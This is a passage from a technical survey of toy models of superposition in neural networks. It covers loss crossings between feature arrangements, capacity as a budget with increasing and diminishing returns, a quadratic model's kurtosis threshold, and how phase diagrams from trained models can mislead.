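The first line resembles the linear loss from the first section, with feature benefit and interference. The second line is new and favors weights of the same sign. It comes from the average of x₁x₂, which is p²/4. The features are independent, so x₁ carries no information about x₂. But neither feature is ever negative, so adding a little of x₁ to the estimate of x₂ is a crude substitute for adding x₂'s average, which a model without biases cannot do.

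For V = 1, the minimum of this expression is the confused solution, W = (1/√2, 1/√2), with loss p/3 − p²/4. The model that drops one feature and gives it the best bias has the same loss, because the confused model's output has the right average for both features, so its best bias is zero, and each model's loss is the variance of one feature. The antipodal pair with weights of 1 and −1 has loss p²/3, so the confused solution has the lower loss when p is above 4/7.

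*Exact Phase Transitions in TMS* (Gerraty, 2023), a set of conference slides, solves the equal-importance case completely. The loss has a local maximum at W = (0, 0). Its only other critical points (points where its slope is zero) are the confused solution and an antipodal pair, each of which can also appear with both signs flipped. Neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) is a critical point, so in a model without biases, dropping one of two equally important features is never a local optimum.

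The weights of the antipodal pair are not exactly 1 and −1. Their common size, in terms of the density, is

```
|W₁| = |W₂| = √( (8 − 5p) / (2(4 − 3p)) )
```

This is 1 for very rare features and grows smoothly to 1.22 as p approaches 1. Longer vectors partly offset what collisions subtract. They also lower the pair's loss to p²(32 − 25p) / (24(4 − 3p)), which moves its crossing with the confused solution up slightly from a density of 0.571. Gerraty finds the crossing at a sparsity of about 0.418 (a density of 0.582). The two solutions are far apart in weight space, so the best solution changes abruptly where their loss curves cross. McGrath likewise found that the transition appears to be discontinuous.

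Adding the confused solution to the list of candidates changes the bias-free diagram for unequal importances as well. With weights of 1/√2 for both features, its loss is

```
((1 + V)/2) (p/3 − p²/4)
```

The pair's loss contains the same factor of 1 + V as the confused solution's, so the two losses are equal at p = 4/7 for every V. The boundary between the confused solution and dropping the extra feature is p = 4(1 − V)/(3(1 + V)). Two new triple points, at p = 4/7 with V = 0.4 and V = 2.5, replace the original one at V = 1 and p = 1. Between these two values of V, the confused region covers every p above 4/7. On fully dense inputs it extends from V = 1/7 to V = 7, which fits McGrath's description of the regime.

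Considering only fixed weights understates how far sharing extends. At V = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the three-candidate diagram puts the model in the shared region, with a loss of 0.090 for the pair and 0.100 for dropping the extra feature. Substituting W = (0.85, 0.5) into the formula above gives a lower loss, 0.076. This solution fits none of the three labels. Both features have vectors in the same direction, and the less important feature's vector is shorter.

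McGrath found a similar effect among the antipodal solutions. Many minima of the exact loss resemble one of the three candidates but have different weights, and the minimum can move smoothly through weight space as the sparsity changes. In a numerical minimisation with V = 0.2, the extra feature's best weight is about −0.93 at p = 0.2 and about −0.85 at p = 0.3. At p = 0.3, W = (1.05, −0.84) has a loss of 0.0167, against 0.018 for W = (1, −1) and 0.020 for dropping the feature. As the inputs become denser, the extra feature's vector shortens gradually before any jump. McGrath concluded that this drift explains the blur around the triple point. Some of his loss surfaces also have two separate minima, which affects what training finds.

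The trained diagram, unlike McGrath's formula, comes from models with biases, and biases remove most of the confused solution's advantage. Dropping the extra feature, with the best bias, gives a loss of V(p/3 − p²/4). The confused solution's loss is (1 + V)/2 times (p/3 − p²/4), which is higher whenever V is below 1. By symmetry, dropping the first feature is better than the confused solution whenever V is above 1, and all three solutions tie only at V = 1.

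Near V = 1 the choice makes little difference. Suppose W = (cos θ, sin θ), with the best biases and inputs dense enough that the ReLU rarely acts. The loss is then approximately

```
(p/3 − p²/4) (V cos²θ + sin²θ)
```

At V = 0.9, the loss at the worst angle is only 11 percent higher than at the best. At V = 1, the loss is the same at every angle, to this approximation. Training therefore only weakly favors a dedicated feature over a mixture when inputs are dense and the importances are nearly equal. The colours there should be mixed even if every run finds a solution close to the best. This is a second possible source of blur, and it would lie above the triple point, where the dropped and dedicated regions meet.

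### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues repeated the exercise with three features and two dimensions. Two features have importance 1, and the third, the extra feature, has importance V. They describe each candidate W by the one input direction it ignores. If W ignores (0, 0, 1), the model drops the extra feature. If W ignores (0, 1, 1), raising features 2 and 3 by the same amount leaves the hidden vector unchanged, so their directions are opposite and feature 1 has a dimension to itself.

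The losses follow from the two-feature case, because features in perpendicular dimensions do not interfere. Without biases and with vectors of length 1, they are:

| Direction ignored | What the model stores | Loss | Outcome for the extra feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | The two ordinary features, one dimension each | Vp/3 | Dropped |
| (1, 0, 0) | One ordinary feature and the extra one, one dimension each | p/3 | Dedicated |
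| (0, 1, 1) | The extra feature paired with an ordinary one, the other ordinary one alone | p²(1 + V)/6 | Shared |
| (1, 1, 0) | The two ordinary features as a pair, the extra one alone | p²/3 | Dedicated |

When the inputs are sparse enough for the model to store all three features, two of them must share a dimension. As in the twenty-feature experiment, the loss is lowest when the two least important features share. If V is below 1, the extra feature is one of those two. If V is above 1, the two ordinary features share and the extra one gets its own dimension. The switch happens at V = 1 at every density, so the boundary is a line parallel to the density axis.

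At this boundary the length of the extra feature's vector is 1 on both sides, but its overlap drops from 1 to 0 and its capacity rises from 1/2 to 1. The loss curves cross here too, because as V grows, the loss keeps rising for the solution that pairs the extra feature and stays constant for the solution that gives it a dimension.

The other boundary is the same as before, so for V below 1 the model drops the extra feature when p is above 2V/(1 + V). For V above 1, the extra feature gets its own dimension at every density, because the ordinary features can share the other one. In the two-feature model, which has only one dimension, an important extra feature has to share it on sparse inputs, because otherwise the model would lose the other feature entirely.

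The phase diagrams of trained models look like the calculated ones. Elhage and colleagues thought their trained and theoretical diagrams together suggested a real phase change between strategies. The undivided three-in-two models of Chaudhari and colleagues drop the extra feature when it is less important than the others and input density is medium to high, as the formula predicts.

A bias again lowers the loss from dropping a feature, and the boundary for V below 1 becomes p = 4V/(2 + 5V), as in the two-feature case. For V above 1, the bias also adds a boundary at p = 4/7, above which dropping one ordinary feature gives a lower loss (p/3 − p²/4) than pairing the two (p²/3). The diagram doesn't show this boundary because it records only what happens to the extra feature, which has its own dimension on both sides.

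### The omitted triangle

The four candidates do not include three equal-length vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, an arrangement in which W maps (1, 1, 1) to zero. Elhage and colleagues note that they did not consider this solution, but later in the same paper they say that an equilateral triangle is optimal for three equally important and equally sparse features. If so, the theoretical diagram would be wrong around V = 1.

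We can work out the triangle's loss the same way as the pair's. If the vectors have length 1 and there are no biases, the readout of feature 1 is ReLU(x₁ − (x₂ + x₃)/2), and the other two readouts have the same form.

1. If one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative readouts and there is no error.
2. If two are active, with values x and y, the first has error min(x, y/2) and the second has error min(y, x/2). The third correctly reads zero. Each squared error averages 1/16, so the input costs 1/8.
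3. If all three are active, each feature's error is the smaller of its own value and the average of the other two. The squared error averages 1/6, so the input costs 1/2.

Exactly two of the three features are active with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³. The total is

```
(3/8) p² (1 − p) + (1/2) p³ = p² (3 + p) / 8
```

Pairing two features in one dimension and giving the third its own has a loss of p²/3. The triangle has a higher loss at every density, by 12.5 percent for very rare features and by 50 percent when p = 1. Unequal importances do not help the triangle. With vectors of length 1, its loss is (2 + V)p²(3 + p)/24, which is higher than the loss of the better pairing for every V.

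The triangle has a higher total error because any two of its features interfere when active together, whereas in the other arrangement only the antipodal pair does. The interference on each feature in the triangle is only half of the other's value, so the error is 1/16 per feature, compared with 1/6 in the antipodal pair. Counting both features in each collision, the triangle's three possible collisions add up to 3/8, compared with 1/3 for the pair's single collision.

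Could better lengths and biases reverse this? For sufficiently rare features they cannot. Inputs with no or one active feature then dominate the loss, so any competitive solution must handle those almost perfectly. That forces the vectors to have lengths close to 1, the biases to be close to 0, and no two vectors to be less than 90 degrees apart. Only the angles are left to choose. If two vectors have inner product −g, a collision between them costs

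```
2 (g²/3 − g³/6)
```

The three angles must each be at least 90 degrees and add up to 360. Trying different combinations gives the lowest total, 1/3, at 180, 90 and 90 degrees, which is the pair plus a dedicated feature. The triangle's total, 3/8, is a shallow local minimum. Changing its angles by a few degrees raises the total very slightly, but moving them further toward a pair lowers it.

Adjusting the vectors' lengths matters more at higher densities. With zero biases and the best common length for the triangle's vectors, the triangle's loss at p = 0.5 falls from 0.109 to 0.095. The pair's loss falls from 0.083 to 0.081, so it is still lower. The pair also has the lower loss at p = 0.2 and p = 0.8. Biases could change the comparison at medium densities, because a positive bias offsets what collisions subtract and so helps both arrangements, perhaps by different amounts. A numerical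 search over lengths, angles and biases together would settle it. Above p = 4/7 the comparison no longer matters, because storing one feature alone and the average of the other two gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than both.

So the remark about the equilateral triangle does not hold for three rare, independent features, and the sparse part of the diagram is still correct without the triangle. The remark would be harmless for a loss that counts only inputs with one active feature, because the triangle and the pair both have zero loss there.

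The triangle can still turn up in trained models. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) derives an exact loss formula for this kind of model and finds that regular polygons are critical points when there are two hidden dimensions. If such a point is also a local minimum, gradient descent can stop there even when a better solution exists.

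## Why a feature gets all, part or none of a dimension

The calculations for two and three features compare a few candidate solutions and pick the one with the lowest loss. This locates the boundaries but doesn't explain why sharing becomes worthwhile only below some density, or why some transitions are sudden and others gradual. Scherlis and colleagues give a general explanation in the paper that defines capacity (2022, revised March 2025). A layer with m dimensions has at most m units of capacity to divide among its features, and the best network divides them to minimize the loss.

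### Capacity as a budget

Written as an optimisation problem, the choice is

```
minimise    Σᵢ Lᵢ(Cᵢ)
subject to  Σᵢ Cᵢ ≤ m   and   0 ≤ Cᵢ ≤ 1
```

This form assumes that the loss splits into one term per feature, with Lᵢ depending only on how much capacity feature i has and not on which features it shares with. It also assumes that the budget is the only constraint linking the features, so that a network can realise any division of the m units. The proof that each division has some W that realises it supports the second assumption, but the vectors of that W may not have the lengths that minimise the loss, so the lengths need a separate check.

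Define a feature's marginal gain as the amount by which the loss falls per unit of extra capacity, −∂Lᵢ/∂Cᵢ. At the optimum there is a common price, which is the marginal gain that the last bit of the budget brings. The three outcomes correspond to three conditions:

- A shared feature (0 < Cᵢ < 1) has a marginal gain equal to the price.
- A dedicated feature (Cᵢ = 1) has a marginal gain at or above the price.
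- A dropped feature (Cᵢ = 0) has a marginal gain at or below the price.

In an optimal division, features that share dimensions have equal marginal gains, because otherwise moving a little capacity from a feature with a lower gain to one with a higher gain would reduce the loss. A dedicated feature can have a higher marginal gain than the shared features because it already has a whole dimension, so its capacity cannot increase. A dropped feature can have a lower one because its capacity is already zero.

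This explains the order in the twenty-feature experiment. Raising a feature's importance multiplies its marginal gain at every capacity. The most important features get a whole dimension because their marginal gains are above the threshold even at full capacity. The least important get none because theirs are below it even at zero capacity, and features in between may get a fraction.

### Increasing and diminishing returns

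Whether a feature settles at a fraction of a dimension depends on how its marginal gain changes as it receives more capacity. The feature has increasing returns if that gain grows and diminishing returns if it shrinks.

When two features have the same increasing returns, splitting a dimension equally between them gives the highest loss of any split, even though their marginal gains are equal and the condition for sharing holds. Moving a little capacity from one to the other raises the marginal gain of the feature that receives it and lowers that of the feature that loses it. The transfer therefore lowers the loss, and the next transfer lowers it by more, until one feature has the whole dimension and the other has none.

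The same argument applies to any two features with fractional capacity, so at most one feature can keep a fraction. When all m units of capacity are used, the capacities add up to a whole number, so one can't be a fraction while the rest are 0 or 1. So if every feature has increasing returns, no features share a dimension.

With diminishing returns, the same transfer raises the loss instead, because the marginal gain rises for the feature that gives up capacity and falls for the feature that receives it. The equal-gain point is then a minimum of the loss, and features of similar importance share a dimension.

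The linear model from the first section is exactly between these cases. When its features are independent and it uses its whole budget, the best linear readout leaves a fraction 1 − Cᵢ of feature i's variance unexplained. Its loss therefore falls linearly with capacity and the marginal gain is constant, so sharing can match dedicated dimensions but never beat them.

### The quadratic model

Scherlis and colleagues wanted a network for which they could calculate these curves exactly. Its target is a weighted sum of squares,

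```
y = Σᵢ vᵢ xᵢ²
```

and the network has m hidden neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it, and the output adds up the neurons and a bias:

```
ỹ = Σₐ (Σᵢ Wₐᵢ xᵢ)² + b = xᵀWᵀWx + b
```

The features are independent, each with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis k, which is the average of xᵢ⁴ under this scaling. The coefficients vᵢ act as importances, and V is the extra feature's coefficient when all the others are 1. These coefficients are on a different scale from the importances in the ReLU output model, because the loss from ignoring a feature here grows with the square of its coefficient.

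To get the expected loss, expand (ỹ − y)² and average. A term that contains some feature to the first power averages to zero, because the features are independent with mean 0. With the best bias, what remains is

```
E[L] = (k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)²  +  2 Σ(i≠j) (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²
```

Scherlis and colleagues interpret the two sums as errors in correlations. In the data, the target y has covariance (k − 1)vᵢ with xᵢ², and the network's output has covariance (k − 1)‖Wᵢ‖². The first sum penalises errors in these true correlations. The target has no covariance with xᵢxⱼ, the product of two different features, but the output has covariance 2Wᵢ·Wⱼ with it. The second sum penalises these hallucinated correlations.

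For example, one neuron with W = (1, −1) outputs

```
(x₁ − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂
```

Both squares are correct, but the last term should not be there. With W = (1, 1) it becomes +2x₁x₂, which adds the same loss, so the two arrangements are equally good in the quadratic model, though not in the ReLU output model.

Kurtosis, k, matters because it sets the size of the true correlations relative to the hallucinated ones. The variance of xᵢ² is k − 1, while the variance of xᵢxⱼ is 1 for any k. As k grows, missing a feature adds more loss, but the loss from a given overlap stays the same.

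Sparsity raises kurtosis. If a feature is non-zero with probability p and its non-zero values have mean 0, its kurtosis is that of the non-zero values divided by p. Values spread uniformly over a symmetric interval have a kurtosis of 9/5, so

```
k = 9 / (5p)
```

Keeping the variance at 1 means rarer features take larger values when they occur. This convention does not change the best W, because multiplying every input by the same constant only rescales the loss.

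### The best division

Write ℓᵢ for the squared length ‖Wᵢ‖². The definition of capacity says that the squared overlaps of feature i with all the others add up to ℓᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1). Substituting this into the loss gives

```
E[L] = Σᵢ [ (k − 1)(ℓᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2ℓᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1) ]
```

so in this model the loss really does split into one term per feature. For a given capacity, the squared length that minimises feature i's term is

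```
ℓᵢ = (k − 1) vᵢ Cᵢ / (2 + (k − 3) Cᵢ)
```

At this length the feature's loss and marginal gain are

```
loss           = 2 (k − 1) vᵢ² (1 − Cᵢ) / (2 + (k − 3) Cᵢ)
marginal gain  = 2 [ (k − 1) vᵢ / (2 + (k − 3) Cᵢ) ]²
```

Capacity appears in the gain only through the product (k − 3)Cᵢ in the denominator. If k is above 3, the denominator grows with capacity and returns diminish. If k is below 3, it shrinks and returns increase. At k = 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian distribution, capacity drops out and returns are constant. For a feature with coefficient 1 and uniform symmetric values, the marginal gains are:

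| Density p | Kurtosis k | Gain at capacity 0 | Gain at capacity 1/2 | Gain at capacity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 144.5 | 6.4 | 2 |

With six such features and three dimensions, giving three features a dimension each leaves a loss of 2.4 at p = 1, while giving all six half a dimension each leaves 3.4. At p = 0.1, the first option leaves 51 and the second leaves 10.7, because a small amount of capacity removes most of the loss from a rare feature.

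For k above 3, set each shared feature's marginal gain equal to a price, which is convenient to write as 2λ². Solving for the capacity gives

```
Cᵢ = [ (k − 1) vᵢ/λ − 2 ] / (k − 3)
```

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The number λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to m. The network uses its whole budget here because the marginal gain is never negative.

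Under the formula, a feature gets no dimension if its coefficient is at most 2λ/(k − 1), its own dimension if the coefficient is at least λ, and a shared dimension if the coefficient is in between. The upper threshold is (k − 1)/2 times the lower one. This ratio is 8.5 at k = 18 and falls to 1 at k = 3, where no coefficient leads to sharing.

Scherlis and colleagues minimised the loss as if the vectors' lengths and capacities could be chosen freely, so whether a matrix W can have the optimal values of both still needs checking. At the optimum, a shared feature's squared length is λCᵢ, proportional to its capacity. Vectors spread evenly over the subspace they share have this property, so such a W exists. In it, all the shared features form one large group, and each dedicated feature has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

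### Six features in three dimensions

Scherlis and colleagues drew the phase diagram for n = 6 and m = 3, with five ordinary features of coefficient 1 and one extra feature of coefficient V. The boundaries follow from the formula. At the lower edge of the shared region, the extra feature has just reached capacity 0 and the other five split three dimensions, with 3/5 each. At the upper edge, the extra feature has a whole dimension and the others have 2/5 each. For general n and m, the edges are

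```
lower edge   V = 2(n − 1) / [ 2(n − 1) + (k − 3) m ]
upper edge   V = (k − 1)(n − 1) / [ 2(n − 1) + (k − 3)(m − 1) ]
```

These apply for k of at least 3 and give the following values for six features in three dimensions.

| Density p | Kurtosis k | Dropped below V = | Dedicated above V = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
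| 0.01 | 180 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

At p = 0.6 the edges coincide, and at that density and above, the extra feature jumps from being dropped to having its own dimension as V passes 1. If V is slightly below 1 and the inputs are dense, the best network gives three of the five ordinary features a dimension each and drops the other two along with the extra one. Because the five are identical, nothing in the data determines which three it keeps.

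At p = 0.1, the extra feature's capacity rises gradually from 0 to 1 as V increases, while the others give up capacity.

| V | Capacity of the extra feature | Capacity of each other feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 |

The three conditions on marginal gain hold throughout this table. At V = 0.1, the extra feature's marginal gain at zero capacity is 1.4, below the threshold of 4.8. At V = 1, all six features have a marginal gain of 6.4. At V = 3, the extra feature's marginal gain at full capacity is still 18, above the threshold of 9.0, but a feature cannot have more than one dimension.

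As features become rarer, the lower edge falls toward 0 and the upper edge rises toward (n − 1)/(m − 1), here 2.5. The upper edge stops there because, for very large k, the formula gives shared features capacity in proportion to their coefficients, and the whole dimension given to the extra feature is 2.5 times the 2/5 given to each of the others. So even an extremely rare feature gets its own dimension if its coefficient is more than 2.5 times that of the rest. When m = 1, the upper edge has no such limit, as in Elhage and colleagues' diagram for two features in one dimension.

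Scherlis and colleagues trained quadratic networks across the same range of densities and coefficients, and the capacities they measured agreed with these predictions.

### The critical point

In the diagram, the best capacity jumps across the line V = 1 when k is below 3. The line ends at k = 3, and for larger k the capacity changes without a jump. Boiling water shows the same pattern. Liquid water and steam have different densities, so the density jumps at the boiling line. At higher temperature and pressure, the two densities approach each other until the line ends at a critical point. Beyond that point, water changes gradually from liquid-like to gas-like.

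An order parameter is a quantity that corresponds to density. Capacity is a poor choice here because its jump from 0 to 1 stays the same size all along the line. Scherlis and colleagues suggest the marginal gain instead. Just above V = 1, the extra feature has its own dimension and its gain is 2, however dense the inputs are. Just below V = 1, it is dropped and its gain is (k − 1)²/2, which is 0.32 for fully dense inputs, 0.78 at p = 0.8 and 2 at p = 0.6. The gap between the two gains therefore shrinks to zero at p = 0.6, where k = 3.

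At the critical point, every feature with coefficient 1 has a marginal gain of 2 at every capacity. Any division that uses up the three dimensions gives the same loss, 6, so each feature could be dropped, share a dimension or have its own without increasing the loss.

Scherlis and colleagues list some ways the resemblance fails. In a typical physical system, the order parameter varies smoothly past the end of the line, but here the marginal gain has kinks at both edges of the shared region. Water has no boundary beyond its critical point, but the quadratic model has two, which start at the critical point and move apart. For six features in three dimensions, they lie at roughly V = 1 − 0.3(k − 3) and V = 1 + 0.3(k − 3).

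Researchers also don't know whether neural networks have a counterpart to critical exponents, the numbers that describe how fast quantities change near a critical point. Very different physical systems often share the same critical exponents. In the small model's formulas, the gap in marginal gain shrinks in proportion to 3 − k. In the simplest physical theories of critical points, the order parameter shrinks as the square root of the distance from the critical point. The formulas describe only one small model, so they don't establish that the gap closes at the same rate in any other network.

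### A number as output, or the whole input

The quadratic network outputs a single number, while the ReLU output model reconstructs every feature. Scherlis and colleagues, who studied the quadratic network, describe its task as nonlinear computation and the other model's as data compression. This difference is a serious objection to treating k = 3 as a general threshold, and the two models behave differently.

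With three equally important features and two dimensions, diminishing returns in the quadratic model with k above 3 favour equal shares, so each feature gets 2/3 of a dimension, for example in a triangle of vectors 120 degrees apart. At k = 18, the triangle has a loss of 2.83, compared with 3.58 for pairing two features and giving the third its own dimension. For rare features in the ReLU output model, the calculation in the previous section gave the opposite result, with a lower loss for the pair and dedicated feature than for the triangle.

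Capacity alone also doesn't determine the ReLU model's loss. At p = 0.1 and without biases, the confused pair has about nine times the loss of the antipodal pair, although both pairs have the same capacities. To apply the budget argument, we have to compare the best arrangement at each capacity.

For antipodal pairs, this works out neatly. Suppose that stored vectors have length 1 and zero bias, that a dropped feature has its best bias, and that the antipodal pair is the only shared arrangement. Each feature's loss then depends only on its own importance and on whether its capacity is 0, 1/2 or 1. Per unit of importance, it is:

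| Capacity | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| 1/2 | p²/6 |
| 1 | 0 |

The first half of a dimension lowers the loss by p/3 − 5p²/12, and the second half lowers it by p²/6. Returns diminish when the first half lowers the loss more, which happens when p is below 4/7. The direct comparison of losses put the triple point at the same density. So the budget argument correctly locates the change from increasing to diminishing returns for a ReLU model with a different loss, using that model's own losses and not kurtosis.

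It also explains why that model's capacities tend to stay at exactly 1/2. At p = 0.1, the first half-dimension reduces a feature's loss 17.5 times as much as the second. Features in the same model can therefore all have half a dimension each even if their importances differ by up to a factor of 17.5. Rare features do better with a capacity of 1/2 or 1 than with one in between, because returns increase over this range. The triangle's loss at capacity 2/3 is p²/8 per feature, so each unit of capacity reduces the loss by 0.25p² between 1/2 and 2/3 and by 0.375p² between 2/3 and 1.

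Scherlis and colleagues connect the difference to the sizes of the groups in which features share dimensions. In one large group, features can receive capacity in any proportion, but their capacities then determine the lengths of their vectors, apart from one overall scale. This doesn't hurt the quadratic model, because its best lengths are already proportional to capacity. With many small groups, the capacities in each group must add up to a whole number, which is a constraint in addition to the budget, but the network can scale each group separately. They suggest that the ReLU output model benefits from this separate scaling. In much wider ReLU models, Guo and colleagues found that identical rare features divide into a stored group and a dropped group, whereas the quadratic model with k above 3 would give them all equal capacity.

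Shi and colleagues warn that applying the threshold to another model requires specifying the relevant moment, the objective, and whether the features average zero. A direct transfer can be far off, as in the ReLU output model, whose features take values in [0, 1] and so don't average zero. Once the mean is subtracted, their kurtosis reaches 3 at a density of about 0.41, well below the triple point.

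### When the features are sparse and the network still doesn't share

Scherlis and colleagues saw more sharing at higher sparsity in every model they tried, including models with different activation functions. They conjectured that sparsity and diminishing returns are fundamentally connected. If so, similar and sufficiently rare features should share dimensions in most networks.

A later experiment shows that the loss matters too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Each input is non-zero with probability 0.02, and non-zero values are uniform between −1 and 1, so its kurtosis is 90. In the quadratic model, 100 equal features with this kurtosis would each get half a dimension.

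When the network was trained on squared error, it computed half of the features perfectly and ignored the other half. When it was trained on the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 about equally well. Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect. The spread of the error over the features, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, was about 1.0 for squared error and below 0.05 for all the higher exponents.

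They tried the fourth power because it penalises large errors more heavily, so it should favour networks that are roughly right about everything. The first improvement to a badly handled feature then becomes worth more. A rough calculation suggests why 2 might be the dividing line. With a linear readout, the squared error on a feature falls in proportion to 1 − C. If errors shrink without changing shape, a loss with exponent q falls roughly as (1 − C)^(q/2), so returns are constant at q = 2 and diminishing for any larger q. This is only a plausible explanation of the result, because their network is not linear and they did not measure capacities.

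The conditions on marginal gain apply to any loss for which each feature's curve can be calculated, and to any definition of capacity in which the capacities share a fixed total. Scherlis and colleagues have no general way to define capacity for other architectures and losses, so they could not say how to change a loss to give a network increasing returns and keep its features apart. A reader had proposed such a change to make networks easier to interpret.

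Applying the account to one layer of a larger network also requires knowing what the features are. With synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the features and can compute the marginal gain of each. In a trained network the features are unknown, and searching for the direction with the most extreme marginal gain would not necessarily find a feature. The gain is not a linear function of a feature's vector, so a mixture of several features can use capacity better than any one of them.

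## What counts as a phase change, and whether training finds it

In the two-feature model, "phase change" means precisely that two loss curves cross and the weights with the lowest loss switch from one arrangement to another. Papers on superposition also use the term for three other events. Any of the four can happen without the others, so evidence for one doesn't establish the rest.

| Claim | What varies | What changes abruptly |
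|---|---|---|
| Loss crossing | Density or importance of the features | The weights with the lowest loss |
| Large-size transition | Density, importance or width, in ever larger models | A property of the whole model, such as the share of features it stores |
| Bayesian transition | Number of training samples | The arrangement that is most probable given the data |
| Training transition | Number of training steps | The weights of a single run |

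Elhage and colleagues claimed that the losses of competing solutions cross. They used "phase change" in the general sense of a "discontinuous change", rather than the technical sense of "a discontinuity arising in the limit of infinite system size".

Physicists usually require that limit because the properties of a warm body are averages over all the states its atoms can be in. With finitely many atoms, these averages vary smoothly with temperature, and a true jump appears only as the number of atoms goes to infinity. In a training problem, the best solution is instead the one with the lowest loss. The lower of two smooth loss curves has a kink wherever they cross, so the change can be perfectly sharp even in a model with two features and one dimension.

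Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse vector from a small number of measurements, does have a large-size transition. Recovery almost always works on one side of a boundary and almost never on the other. Elhage and colleagues note that this boundary is sharp only as the number of dimensions becomes large, and that at finite size the change is fast but continuous. The transition Guo and colleagues study in wide layers is also strictly sharp only in a limit, where the width and the number of active features are both large but far smaller than the total number of features.

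The best solution can also change gradually as a feature's importance varies, as the capacities do in the quadratic model with k above 3.

### The pentagon collapse

The clearest loss crossing in trained models comes from an experiment with five features and two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues gave all five features importance 1 and density 0.05, and the best solution was a regular pentagon. They then varied the density of only one feature. The other four vectors moved away from that feature's vector when it was denser than the others and toward it when it was rarer. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs, and the rare feature's vector went to zero.

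Gradient descent often failed to find the best arrangement, and finding it was much harder with two hidden dimensions than with three. The researchers therefore had to train each model several times and keep the solution with the lowest loss.

Plotting the loss of every run, including the discarded ones, against the varied feature's density gives two curves, one for runs that end as a pentagon and one for runs that end as two pairs. The curves cross, and each continues past the density where its arrangement stops being the best. If the researchers had plotted only the best runs, they would have seen a kink in the lowest loss and a jump in the weights, but not the arrangement with the higher loss on either side. They concluded that the change is a first-order transition.

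A rough calculation shows where the curves should cross. By the exact loss formula in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, by Zhongtian Chen, Edmund Lau and colleagues, which covers inputs with one active feature, a regular pentagon with the best lengths and biases has about 4.7 percent of the error that it would have if it output zero, whichever feature is active. Two antipodal pairs make no error on four of the features and the full error on the fifth. Suppose the fifth feature is q times as dense as the others. The two losses are then in proportion to

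```
pentagon            0.047 (4 + q)
two pairs           q
```

The two losses are equal at q of about 0.2, so the pentagon should collapse when the fifth feature is active about a fifth as often as the others. The true value will differ somewhat, because the pentagon can stretch to suit the rare feature, which lowers its loss and moves the crossing to a smaller q, and because inputs with two active features also contribute to the loss at a density of 0.05.

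### Local minima near a boundary

The pentagon runs raise a problem for phase diagrams made by training, because training may not reach the best solution. Shi and colleagues point out that these diagrams show the solutions that training reached, while the calculated diagrams compare only selected candidates.

McGrath's exact loss for two features has two minima at some combinations of density and importance, even when solutions that differ only by flipping both signs are treated as the same. Training can stop at the worse minimum. He noted that near a transition, the better minimum can have a considerably smaller basin of attraction (the set of starting weights from which training reaches it).

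With equal importances, the two minima are the antipodal pair and the confused solution. Moving from one to the other requires a weight to change sign and so pass through zero, where the loss is at least p/3. At p = 0.582, where Gerraty found that the two solutions tie, both have a loss of 0.109, and the loss at the barrier between them is 0.194. A run that has come close to either solution will stay there if its steps are small. The barrier exists at other densities too, even where one solution is far better than the other.

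McGrath saw no reason why larger models should differ. If they don't, a phase diagram made from trained models can have a boundary in the wrong place, which can be a worse error than a blurred boundary. If most starting weights lead to arrangement A, most runs will still end in A just past the density where A stops being the best, so a map of typical runs extends A's region too far. Similarly, water can stay liquid below its freezing point.

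The usual remedy is to train many models at each point and keep the one with the lowest loss. How well this works depends on how often a single run finds the best solution. If one run in five does, ten runs will all miss it about 11 percent of the time, and if one in twenty does, about 60 percent. Elhage and colleagues also studied a variant of their model with ten features, five neurons and a ReLU on the hidden layer as well as the output. They trained 1,000 models for each one they showed and kept the best. Typical solutions were often similar to the best ones, but selecting the best revealed that the optimal weights kept the same configuration across whole ranges of sparsity.

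Their two-feature diagram instead averages nine of the ten runs at each point. The average is closer to what a typical run does, which is reasonable to map, but it doesn't locate the loss crossing. A map of the best runs comes closer to the crossing but doesn't show how often training would land on the right side of it.

### More data and more training steps

Chen and colleagues compared Bayesian transitions with training transitions in the same model. They used the ReLU output model with six features and two dimensions, in the limit of extreme sparsity. Each input has exactly one active feature, chosen at random, with a value uniform on [0, 1].

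The regular polygons that they proved to be critical points have four to eight corners. A polygon can have fewer corners than there are features, in which case the model drops the rest. Three of these critical points matter most for the comparison:

| Arrangement | What happens to the sixth feature | Learning coefficient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Dropped, with an output of zero | 7 | 0.0687 |
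| Pentagon with one positive bias | Dropped, with its average value as output | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | Stored | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The learning coefficient measures how complex a solution is. For these three solutions, it is half the number of independent directions in which moving the weights and biases changes the loss. The model has 18 parameters, twelve weights and six biases. Rotating all the vectors together never changes the loss, so the hexagon has 17 such directions and a coefficient of 8.5. In the plain pentagon, small changes to the sixth feature's two weights and its bias also leave the loss unchanged, so it has 14 such directions and a coefficient of 7.

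Bayesian statistics assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, and the data then updates these probabilities. The updated distribution is the posterior. With N training samples, an arrangement with loss L and learning coefficient λ has more posterior probability the lower its free energy is, where

```
free energy ≈ N·L + λ·log N + constant
```

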